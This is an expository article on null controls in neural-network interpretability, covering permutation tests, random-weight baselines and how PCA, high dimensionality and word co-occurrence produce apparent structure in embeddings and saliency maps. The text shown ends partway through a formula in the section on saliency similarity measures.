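# Why apparent structure in learned representations often disappears under stronger null controls

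## Null controls and what it means for a signal to vanish

A trained neural network turns each item it handles, such as a word, a gene or a protein, into a list of numbers. Researchers study these numbers to find out what the network has learned, and they often report structure in them. For example, they may find that genes that regulate one another lie close together, or that the numbers for a city's name contain its latitude. Such a finding means little until it is compared with a null control, in which the researcher repeats the analysis on data, labels or a network with that structure removed and measures how strong the result still is. Weak controls are easy to beat, so when a later study uses a stricter one, the reported structure often shrinks and sometimes disappears.

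The best-known false finding of this sort comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They ran a standard analysis, which tests every voxel (a small block of the scanned volume) for a difference in signal between the photograph and rest periods. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a difference at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

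A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is nothing to find, so a threshold of 0.001 lets through about eight voxels in 8,064 by chance. The experimenters had also smoothed the images, as is usual. Smoothing makes neighbouring voxels resemble each other, so false positives form clumps that look like anatomy. Once the experimenters corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25. Omitting this correction was a common mistake at the time. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 relevant articles published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had omitted it.

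*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same exercise with a neural network in place of the salmon. The experimenters replaced the weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for internal activity that correlated with whether each review was positive. Some of it did, at p < 0.05. A correction for the number of tests should remove those correlations, as it did for the salmon. But a simple classifier trained on the same activity also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance. The harder cases in interpretability resemble that classifier, in that their results are comfortably better than chance but chance is the wrong baseline.

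### Embeddings, probes and test statistics

An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an item. These numbers locate the item as a point in a space of many dimensions, so "close", "clustered" and "arranged in a loop" have a literal meaning there. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, studied scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ran cells from an atlas of human tissues through the network, took the numbers each layer produced for each gene, and averaged them across cells to get one embedding per gene per layer.

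The other common tool is the probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activations. If the probe works on items outside its training data, the activations contain the property in a readable form, but the network may not use it.

Each analysis produces a number, the test statistic. For a probe, this is usually accuracy on held-out items. For a test of whether distance separates regulatory gene pairs from other pairs, it is often the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly carries out some task, the statistic can be how faithfully it reproduces the network's behaviour on its own.

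A model can score perfectly on a test without capturing anything about the system it describes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics, where a simplified model of a system counts as successful if its variables predict their own future. A "model" that maps every state of the system to zero meets this criterion perfectly. It passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and the five failures were numerical accidents. A score should therefore be compared with one from a null model, which is a way of generating data that keeps some properties of the real data and destroys the one under test.

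### The p-value and its floor

Suppose a researcher computes the statistic once on the real data, giving $T_{\text{obs}}$, and then $B$ more times on data from the null model, giving $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

that is, one plus the number of null results at least as large as the observed one, divided by $B+1$.

The test is not valid without the 1. If the null is true, the real result is just one more draw from the null model, equally likely to land at any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking, so it comes top with probability $1/(B+1)$, not zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) examines the effect of leaving the 1 out and dividing the bare count by $B$. This gives an unbiased estimate of the desired probability, but rejecting the null whenever the estimate is at or below a threshold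 $\alpha$ means rejecting a true null with probability $(\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1)/(B+1)$. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, this is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended 5%.

The problem gets much worse with many tests. With 30,000 genes, 1,000 shuffles for each and no real effect anywhere, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero, and any correction for multiple testing will leave those p-values at zero.

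The formula also limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 randomisations it cannot fall below 1/21, about 0.048, however strong the effect. Twenty random networks are therefore enough to get below 0.05 in a single test, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats as reassuring. But a study that tests all 12 layers of a network and divides the 0.05 threshold by 12 needs a p-value of about 0.0042 or less, which requires at least 239 randomisations.

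A test with few shuffles can't produce a very small p-value without additional data or assumptions. Kendiukhov reports p = 0.006 for one layer of scGPT with 20 shuffles per condition, but the smallest p-value a single run can give with 20 shuffles is 1/21, or about 0.048. The study used three random seeds, and combining three runs at that minimum with Fisher's formula for independent tests would give 0.0056. If the reported value was calculated this way, it assumes that the runs are independent, which is generous because they sample genes from the same model and tissue.

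### When a shuffle is a fair comparison

This reasoning depends on the real result being "just one more draw". For shuffles, that requires exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, rearranging the items doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Every ordering of the data was then as likely as the one that occurred, so the ranking argument is valid. *Permutation tests of non-exchangeable null models* (2018) restates the classical theorem, which goes back to Henry Scheffé, that a permutation test at level $\alpha$ rejects with probability exactly $\alpha$ when the null density is exchangeable.

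Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, point out that the permitted shuffles must form a group in the mathematical sense, a requirement Phipson and Smyth leave out of their proof. The set has to include the shuffle that changes nothing, the reverse of every shuffle in it, and the combination of any two. People break this rule when they use balanced permutations, which seem especially fair because each new group takes half its members from each of the old groups. The original grouping is not balanced in this sense, so the observed result is not one more draw from the set, and the tests reject true nulls too often.

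Exchangeability also fails when the items differ in some way that matters. Each second of a brain recording resembles the seconds next to it, and shuffling removes that resemblance. Two gene pairs that share a gene are not independent of each other. Co-expression, the tendency of two genes' activity to rise and fall together across cells, causes a similar problem. Suppose co-expressed pairs tend to lie close in an embedding, and regulatory pairs tend to be co-expressed. A shuffle that moves labels freely between co-expressed and other pairs then compares the real data with data in which regulation and co-expression are unrelated.

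### What each null model preserves and destroys

A stronger null preserves more of the simpler properties that could explain a result. The list below orders the usual nulls roughly from weak to strong, though the last does not really belong on the same scale.

Feature shuffling randomly reassigns the values of each embedding coordinate among the genes, independently for each coordinate. Every coordinate keeps its mean, spread and outliers, but the shuffle destroys the combination of values that belonged to each gene, and with it all the distances, clusters and correlations. Kendiukhov ranks this as the weakest control. It is weak because any embedding whose coordinates depend on one another differs from its shuffled copy, whatever the dependence reflects.

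Label shuffling randomly reassigns the labels ("regulatory", "not regulatory") among pairs without changing the embedding. The number of positives also stays the same, so a score cannot look good merely because positives are common. The shuffle breaks the link between a pair's label and its position, but it also breaks the link between the label and everything else, including co-expression.

Degree-preserving rewiring applies to networks, and a researcher can make one from an embedding by linking each gene to its dozen or so nearest neighbours. Rewiring then picks two links, A–B and C–D, replaces them with A–D and C–B, and repeats this many times. Each gene keeps the same number of links (its node degree), but its partners are now random. If a result came only from a few genes having very many links, the rewired network will show it too. In Kendiukhov's lung data, loops in the gene embeddings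 beat feature shuffling in 11 of 12 layers, but across the rewiring experiments they beat rewiring in none of 24 tests.

Matched permutation shuffles labels only among items that match on a suspected confounder, a variable that influences both quantities under comparison and so makes them agree without any direct link. Kendiukhov sorted gene pairs into five levels of co-expression and five of node degree, and let labels move only within a combined bin. This shuffle preserves the geometry, the number of positives and the association between label and confounder, and destroys only the association between label and distance among comparable pairs. Wide bins weaken the control because two pairs at opposite ends of a bin are not closely matched. The variable also has to be a confounder. If regulation shapes the embedding through co-expression, matching on co-expression removes a real effect.

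A random-weight baseline keeps the data the same but changes the network. The researcher runs the same analysis on the same architecture with untrained weights, or with trained weights that have been randomised. This removes everything that training put into the weights, so any remaining result comes from the architecture, the inputs and a freshly fitted probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists finer variants, such as randomising a single block of the network, randomly rotating the activations, or using a partly trained checkpoint, each of which isolates a different possible source of the result.

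*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, describes its random-weight models as a matched reference, not a permutation null. The distinction matters because reshuffling the data cannot turn a trained network into an untrained one, so exchangeability of the data does not justify the comparison. A low p-value here means that the trained network's score is higher than random networks of this design tend to produce. The size of that difference is more useful than the p-value.

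Random weights control for architecture but not co-expression, and matched permutation does the reverse. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), written for networks trained on electrical recordings of the brain, therefore requires several controls in sequence. The pretrained network must beat handcrafted features, by more than the statistical uncertainty where the data allow that check. The published list of its training data must not include any test patients. If the network passes both checks, it is compared with an untrained copy of itself and with a probe trained on shuffled labels. A claim that fails at one stage need not go through the later ones.

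### A worked example with 1,000 gene pairs

Some invented numbers make the difference between plain and matched shuffling concrete. Take 1,000 gene pairs, of which 500 are strongly co-expressed. Of those, 60% lie close together in the embedding. Of the other 500, only 20% do. That makes 300 + 100 = 400 close pairs, or 40% overall. Now let 100 of the pairs be regulatory, meaning that one gene controls the other, with 80 of them in the co-expressed half and 20 in the other half. Assume that the embedding contains nothing about regulation beyond co-expression. The expected number of close regulatory pairs is then

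$$80 \times 0.6 + 20 \times 0.2 = 52.$$

Plain label shuffling scatters the 100 labels over all 1,000 pairs, so it gives 40 close ones on average. The standard deviation of that count is

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times \tfrac{900}{999}} \approx 4.65,$$

where the last factor is there because no pair can receive two labels. An observed count of 52 is therefore $z = (52-40)/4.65 \approx 2.6$ standard deviations above the null, with a p-value below 0.01. As an AUROC it is about 0.57. By the usual standards this is a publishable result.

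Matched permutation shuffles labels only within each half, so 80 labels always fall in the half where 60% of pairs are close, and 20 in the half where 20% are close. The null expectation is now 48 + 4 = 52 close pairs, and the signal is zero. Within each half, the AUROC is 0.5.

The plain shuffling test correctly shows that regulatory labels are associated with closeness here. The error is reading that association as evidence that the network has learned regulation.

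A signal can also shrink without disappearing. If 62 of the regulatory pairs were close and the totals stayed the same, the excess would be 22 pairs under plain shuffling ($z \approx 4.7$) and 10 under matched permutation ($z \approx 2.3$). Co-expression would then account for a little over half of the apparent regulatory signal.

Even those 10 pairs are not yet evidence of regulation, since something that nobody matched on may account for them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measures a similar gap between association and causation in sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often name a feature after the concept that accompanies it. A feature passed the first test if some next word accompanied it more than four times as often as that word's base rate, and all 16 deliberately meaningless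 features failed. The experimenters then deleted features that had passed and checked whether the model got worse at predicting the named word in particular. This happened for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The first test was therefore informative, but more than half of the names that passed it lacked causal support. Some of those names may still be correct, because the deletion test can miss real effects.

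### Four meanings of "vanished"

When a signal disappears under a stronger null, four quite different things may have happened.

A signal may vanish under a null control because the method finds its pattern in anything, including a dead salmon's brain scan or a model that maps every input to zero. In that case, the original finding is not evidence about the object under study, and other results from the same pipeline are suspect until someone has tested it on a case known to lack the pattern.

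In the gene-pair example, by contrast, the pattern is real but has a simpler cause. Regulatory pairs do lie closer together than average, and this result is repeatable and could help predict new regulatory pairs. But co-expression explains it, and a biologist who can measure co-expression directly does not need the network for that. The pattern therefore does not justify saying that the network learned regulation.

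A pattern can also come from the input. The classifier on the random-weight BERT probably belongs in this category rather than with the salmon, despite the paper's title. A random network still passes on, in garbled form, which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment. The probe reads information that is really there, but that information doesn't come from training.

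What counts as input depends on which parts of the network the researcher randomises. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a test of whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents geography. The experimenters randomised the model's main blocks but kept its token embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each piece of text before any further processing. Those embeddings already carried some information about latitude and longitude, and the trained blocks had added more by the last layers. But the token embeddings are also learned during training, so calling the information "inherited" means only that the later blocks did not compute it.

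Finally, the test may have lacked power, which is the ability to detect an effect that exists. If regulation really added ten percentage points to a pair's chance of lying close, in both halves of the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, matched permutation at the 5% level would detect this only somewhat more than half the time. With 20 regulatory pairs instead of 100, the test would usually miss the effect. Fine matching reduces power further, because it leaves fewer comparable pairs to shuffle, and a bin that contains only regulatory pairs contributes nothing. Bennett and colleagues raise the same worry about brain scans. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of voxels as if each were a separate test. Since neighbouring voxels are highly correlated, this can remove real activity along with the false.

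A result can be "not significant" because there is no effect or because the test was too weak to detect one. The size of the excess and its margin of error often show which. An excess of 0 percentage points, give or take 1, and an excess of 8, give or take 9, are both not significant, but only the first is good evidence that there is no effect.

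## Mathematical results on patterns that arise from simpler properties of data

Researchers can calculate what a null control would give for some patterns without running one. Data that vary smoothly produce waves and arches, regardless of the process that generated them. Data with very many dimensions produce right angles, and words that tend to occur together produce circles and trees.

### How principal component analysis produces waves

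Many of these results concern principal component analysis (PCA), a common way to plot high-dimensional data in two dimensions. PCA finds the direction in which the data points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on.

A square matrix $C$ containing the similarity of every pair of points is enough to find the points' coordinates along these directions. An eigenvector of $C$ is a list of numbers, one per point, for which multiplying by $C$ scales every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. After centring, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the points' coordinates on the first component, up to scale, and the eigenvalue gives the variance along that component.

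Now suppose that $n$ points lie at equal steps around a cycle, like the hours of a day, and that the similarity of two points depends only on the number of steps between them, so $C_{jk} = c(j-k)$. Such a matrix is circulant, which means that each row is the row above it moved one place to the right. Multiply it by a wave that completes $m$ cycles around the ring, $v_k = e^{2\pi i m k/n}$, and substitute $r = j-k$:

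$$\sum_k c(j-k)\, e^{2\pi i m k/n} = e^{2\pi i m j/n} \sum_r c(r)\, e^{-2\pi i m r/n} = \lambda_m v_j.$$

The result is the same wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector for any function $c$. Because similarity is the same in both directions, the eigenvalue simplifies to $\lambda_m = \sum_r c(r)\cos(2\pi m r/n)$, and the sine and cosine with $m$ cycles both have this eigenvalue. If similarity falls off smoothly with distance, slow waves usually have the largest eigenvalues, because the cosine in this formula is still close to 1 at the short distances where $c$ is large.

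Take the four seasons as a small example, and let a season have similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 2.2, represents the average, which PCA removes. The next two eigenvectors are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), each with eigenvalue 0.8, and the last is (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2. Plotted on the first two remaining components, the four seasons are evenly spaced around a circle, in order, and these components account for 1.6/1.8, or 89%, of the variance. The only input was that neighbouring seasons are more alike than opposite ones.

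A sequence with two ends, such as the years of a century, gives a Toeplitz matrix, which is also constant along its diagonals but doesn't wrap around. For long sequences, its eigenvectors are close to waves too. The first is roughly half a wave, low at one end and high at the other. The second is roughly a whole wave, high at both ends and low in the middle. Plotting the second against the first gives an arch.

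### Waves in genetic maps and brain recordings

Population geneticists often colour each place on a map by its inhabitants' average score on a principal component. According to *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues interpreted the gradients in such maps of Europe as traces of ancient human expansions. Novembre and Stephens showed in 2008 that similar gradients can arise without any expansion, if populations have reached equilibrium under isolation by distance. Isolation by distance means that people mostly have children with people who live nearby, so genetic similarity falls with distance. The derivation above uses the same assumption, here extended to two dimensions.

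François and colleagues later simulated the spread of farming across Europe, with different amounts of interbreeding between farmers and hunter-gatherers. The gradients often ran perpendicular to the expansion. They attributed this to allele surfing, in which a gene variant that happens to be common at the advancing edge of a population spreads along with it. So a gradient alone is poor evidence of an expansion, and even when an expansion did happen, its direction may differ from the gradient's.

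The maps still contain information. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, proved that a sample's position on the components follows from average coalescent times, which measure how far back two genomes last shared an ancestor. Migration, isolation and mixing all affect these times, but two histories with the same average times give the same PCA plot. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation in Population Genetic Data*, used models that estimate population structure and try to correct for the similarity that comes from distance alone.

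The same problem occurs over time in brain recordings. If a group of neurons produces a single bump of activity at a random moment on each trial, no trial contains an oscillation. PCA still returns sine waves, because the correlation between activity at two moments depends on the gap between them. The two are correlated only if they are close enough for one bump to cover both. Shinn (2023) described this effect and called the waves phantom oscillations. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording's 2023 commentary on Shinn's paper, points out that methods such as PCA optimise a particular statistical feature of the data (variance, for PCA), and that the result need not match the most intuitive explanation.

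Based on this derivation, researchers can check for a phantom oscillation by changing the length of the recording window. The first component is about half a wave over whatever window they choose, so doubling the window doubles the period, whereas a real rhythm of ten cycles per second keeps its frequency.

### Random walks look low-dimensional

Some researchers use PCA to plot how a network's weights move during training. They had noticed that two components contain most of the variance, so a network with millions of weights seemed to move almost within a plane. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) calculated what PCA produces for a random walk, a path with no structure.

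In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly at right angles to one another, and the similarity matrix depends only on the way the steps add up. Its eigenvectors are again waves. With $n$ steps, the eigenvalue of the $k$-th wave is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left[1 - \cos(\pi k/n)\right]} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

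where the approximation holds when $k$ is small compared with $n$. Variance therefore falls as $1/k^2$. The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ equals $\pi^2/6$, so the $k$-th component's share of the total is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

That gives 61% for the first component, 76% for the first two and about 95% for the first twelve, in a space with arbitrarily many dimensions. Two components plotted against each other trace a Lissajous curve, the looping figure produced when one sine wave sets the horizontal position and another sets the vertical. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these predictions.

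To compare real training with a random walk, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million of them, and projected them onto 30,000 random directions to make the analysis feasible. The variances of the components generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, especially late in training. A random walk with a steady drift in one direction would produce this. The curves in the plots would therefore appear in a random walk anyway, but the drift is a real finding about training, and comparing the variances with those of a random walk reveals it.

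### Surrogate data with the same means and correlations

Algebra like this only covers simple cases. For more complex data, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) proposed generating artificial datasets that have the same simple statistics as the real one and are otherwise as random as possible. They designed the method for recordings of neural populations, which vary across time, neurons and experimental conditions. Activity changes smoothly over time, some neurons behave alike, and some conditions produce similar activity. If activity in motor cortex appears to follow rotational dynamics, for example, a researcher needs to know whether these three kinds of correlation alone would produce the same pattern.

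The surrogate keeps the means and three covariance matrices, one for each axis. Many distributions satisfy these constraints, and the method picks the one with maximum entropy, which is the one that adds the least further structure. When the constraints are means and covariances, this is always a Gaussian distribution. Here its form is quite simple. Take one eigenvector from each covariance matrix, for example a slow wave in time, a group of neurons that fire together and a contrast between two conditions. Multiplied together, they make a pattern over the whole block, and in the surrogate this pattern has variance

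$$\frac{1}{a_i + b_j + c_k},$$

where $a_i$, $b_j$ and $c_k$ are constants for the three eigenvectors, which a computer adjusts until all three covariance matrices match the real ones. Many such surrogates then serve as the null draws in a Monte Carlo test.

This null is much stronger than shuffling time points, which almost any analysis that responds to smoothness will beat.

But the choice of test statistic matters. PCA across neurons depends only on the covariance between neurons, which the surrogate copies. If a few components contain most of the variance in the data, the same will be true of the surrogate, whatever the cause. A result stronger than the surrogate's shows only that the data have structure beyond the means and the three covariance matrices. That structure may come from a dynamical system, or just from the fact that firing rates are never negative, while a Gaussian surrogate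 can go below zero.

### Right angles between concepts

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random vectors of length 1 in $n$ dimensions points along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $n$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square is $1/n$ on average. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 2048$, the number of dimensions of the vectors in Google's small language model Gemma-2B, the standard deviation is 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

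This fact is behind a dispute about how language models represent concepts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) represent a concept such as "animal" as a vector. From assumptions about how such vectors should behave, they prove that hierarchies of meaning produce right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", so that changing from one kind of animal to another does not affect the animal component. A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish should form the corners of a polytope, the general term for shapes like triangles and tetrahedra. Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and report that the results agree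 with the theory.

A blog post at the same conference, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), reran the published code with the same settings on material that should not show the pattern. Vectors for joy were nearly perpendicular to those for sadness, just as in the animal hierarchy. Vectors for five nonsense categories, each a collection of about a hundred unrelated objects, were also nearly perpendicular, and these categories formed polytopes too. The right angles and polytopes remained even when the experimenters replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token, with random ones.

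The joy and sadness test is the least convincing of these. Opposites appear in similar sentences, so a model could reasonably represent them similarly, but the post assumes they should point in opposite directions. The random vectors are harder to dismiss because they contain no meaning.

The post blames a preparatory step as well as the number of dimensions. Park and colleagues measure angles after whitening, a transformation that stretches and squeezes the space until the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction. If the vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening could make every token's vector exactly perpendicular to every other. Any invented hierarchy would then pass the test. Put three arbitrary tokens with perpendicular vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ of length 1 into an invented category, and give the category their average, $w = (a+b+c)/3$. Then

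$$w \cdot (a - w) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0,$$

which is the relation that should hold between "animal" and "mammal". (The post uses the sum of the three vectors instead of their average. The product is then −2, so the example fails as written, but the average repairs it.) Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so the relation no longer holds exactly. The post argues that it should still hold to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that most of the published measurements are no closer to zero than that.

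Polytopes arise even more easily. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie on a plane. In 2,048 dimensions, a few points will practically always be the corners of such a shape, and another random point will practically never fall inside it.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* concludes that the right angles and polytopes arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces. This is a persuasive criticism of the measurements, because it shows that right angles are a bad way to detect a representation of hierarchy if they appear whether or not the model has one. It does not refute the theorem that links hierarchy to right angles, or show that Gemma has no representation of hierarchy.

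### Circles, lines and trees from word co-occurrence

Other patterns do depend on training, but they arise from simple statistics of the training text. Language models tend to represent the months of the year in a circle and historical years along a curved line. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both patterns from how often words appear near each other.

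They start with word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from such counts. For each pair of words $i$ and $j$, let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding them near each other and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate frequencies. The quantity that matters is approximately

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance. Earlier work had shown that word2vec vectors are, to a good approximation, the top eigenvectors of the matrix of these values, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. If the value for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, the months' part of the matrix is circulant, and the circle follows exactly as it did for the four seasons.

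Years have a beginning and an end, so their representations form an open curve. The curve's higher-frequency waves are the "ripples" that other researchers had seen in language models. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance in time. If $\sigma$ is the length scale of this decay, a wave of frequency $k$ has variance proportional to $1/(1+\sigma^2k^2)$. When $\sigma$ is large, the variance becomes nearly proportional to $1/k^2$, as in the random walk. The same argument explains why a simple probe can recover dates, or latitudes and longitudes, from a few components.

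The predictions matched word vectors from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, and largely matched the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a later and slightly larger Gemma model. The curve of years departs from the predictions with kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years are no longer interchangeable with others.

Karkada and colleagues removed the co-occurrences between months by setting every month–month value to what chance would give. With vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Co-occurrence still explains the circle, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, appears near "December" more than near "August". Ten such words were enough to restore the circle, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

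This robustness arises because the eigenvalues for the season grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries of the matrix. With enough seasonal words, the top eigenvectors hardly change. A control that removes a simpler statistic therefore has to remove it everywhere it occurs.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the argument to the hierarchies that Park and colleagues studied. They assume that words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet's tree, and they confirm this in text. For example, suppose "bird" and "fish" have similarity $a$, as do "flower" and "tree", while an animal and a plant have the smaller similarity $b$. Once the mean is removed, the top eigenvector of the similarity matrix is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from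 plants and has eigenvalue $1 + a - 2b$. The eigenvectors that separate bird from fish and flower from tree have eigenvalue $1 - a$, which is smaller because $a > b$. PCA therefore separates the broad branches first and the finer ones later.

Nava and Wyart prove this for whole trees and find the predicted order in word2vec and in Gemma's unembedding vectors. This is a stronger test than checking for right angles, because random vectors would also be nearly perpendicular, but their leading components would not be expected to separate animals from plants. The hierarchy in Gemma therefore seems to be real, even though the right angles were poor evidence for it.

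### Where a pattern comes from and whether a model uses it

A derivation from co-occurrence explains where a pattern comes from, but not whether the model uses it. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use wave-like representations for arithmetic that wraps around, as in "five months after November", and curved representations to decide where to break a line of text. To test whether a model uses a pattern, a researcher has to intervene, for example by moving a month's activation around the circle and checking whether the answer changes to match.

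The derivation does weaken the claim that the model needed a special mechanism to form the pattern. Nava and Wyart draw this conclusion for hierarchies, and it also applies to a calendar circle, since word2vec produces one from pair counts alone. However, pair counts don't explain everything in a language model. "May" is also a common verb, which distorts its word2vec vector so much that Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the months' components. In Gemma, a prompt that clearly uses "May" as a month removes the distortion, and the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. A table with one fixed entry per pair of words can't account for these changes, which Karkada and colleagues leave as an open problem for their theory.

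## Random-weight baselines for saliency maps and probes

Word counts explain some of the patterns that networks learn from text. Other patterns come from the network's architecture and input, without any learning. Researchers can detect these by repeating an analysis on the same architecture with random weights. They have applied this baseline to probes and to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer.

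### Saliency maps from randomised networks

The simplest saliency map is the gradient. For each pixel, it measures how much the score of the chosen class would change if that pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps look noisy, so researchers have developed variants that look cleaner. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it computes the gradient from the output back to the image. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients does the same with the average gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer and marks broad regions.

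Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map can't explain what a network has learned if it stays the same when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages, from the output back towards the image. After each stage they compared new maps for the same photographs with the originals. They also randomised single layers on their own, and repeated the tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing.

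The gradient and GradCAM maps changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation maps barely changed, even when every weight was random. The integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps still showed a bird's outline after several stages of randomization, and they still resembled the originals if the comparison ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. When the comparison included those signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

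In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on digit images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such networks classify new images no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, so a reader could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

One reason is that multiplying an image by random numbers leaves the image recognisable, especially if its background is zero. Another is that convolutional networks respond to edges even without training. Take a network that slides one random 3 × 3 filter $w$ over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

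$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}.$$

In a uniform area the nine values of $a$ are all 1 or all 0, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge some are 1 and some are 0, so the gradient changes. The map therefore shows the edges in the image, even though the filter is random. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, also produces pictures that closely resemble some saliency maps.

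### Objections to the saliency test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task confounds the test. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network also responds to the digit, so the two maps can look alike even if the method works perfectly.

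They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, even on intact digits. In another, they pasted together two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. The random network's map highlighted both objects, while the trained network's highlighted only the espresso.

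These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But the method is still unsafe to use on ordinary photographs of one object, where the map can look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass it on their tasks.

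*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) started from a conflict between the randomisation test and a second test. The second test replaces the regions that a map marks as important with a blurred copy and measures how far the network's score for the class falls. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient on this test, but worse on the randomisation test.

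Part of the explanation is the way researchers measure similarity. A common measure, SSIM, compares small patches $A$ and $B$ from the same place in two maps:

$$m \cdot \frac{2\operatorname{cov}(A,B) + c}{\operatorname{var}(A) + \operatorname{var}(B) + c}.$$

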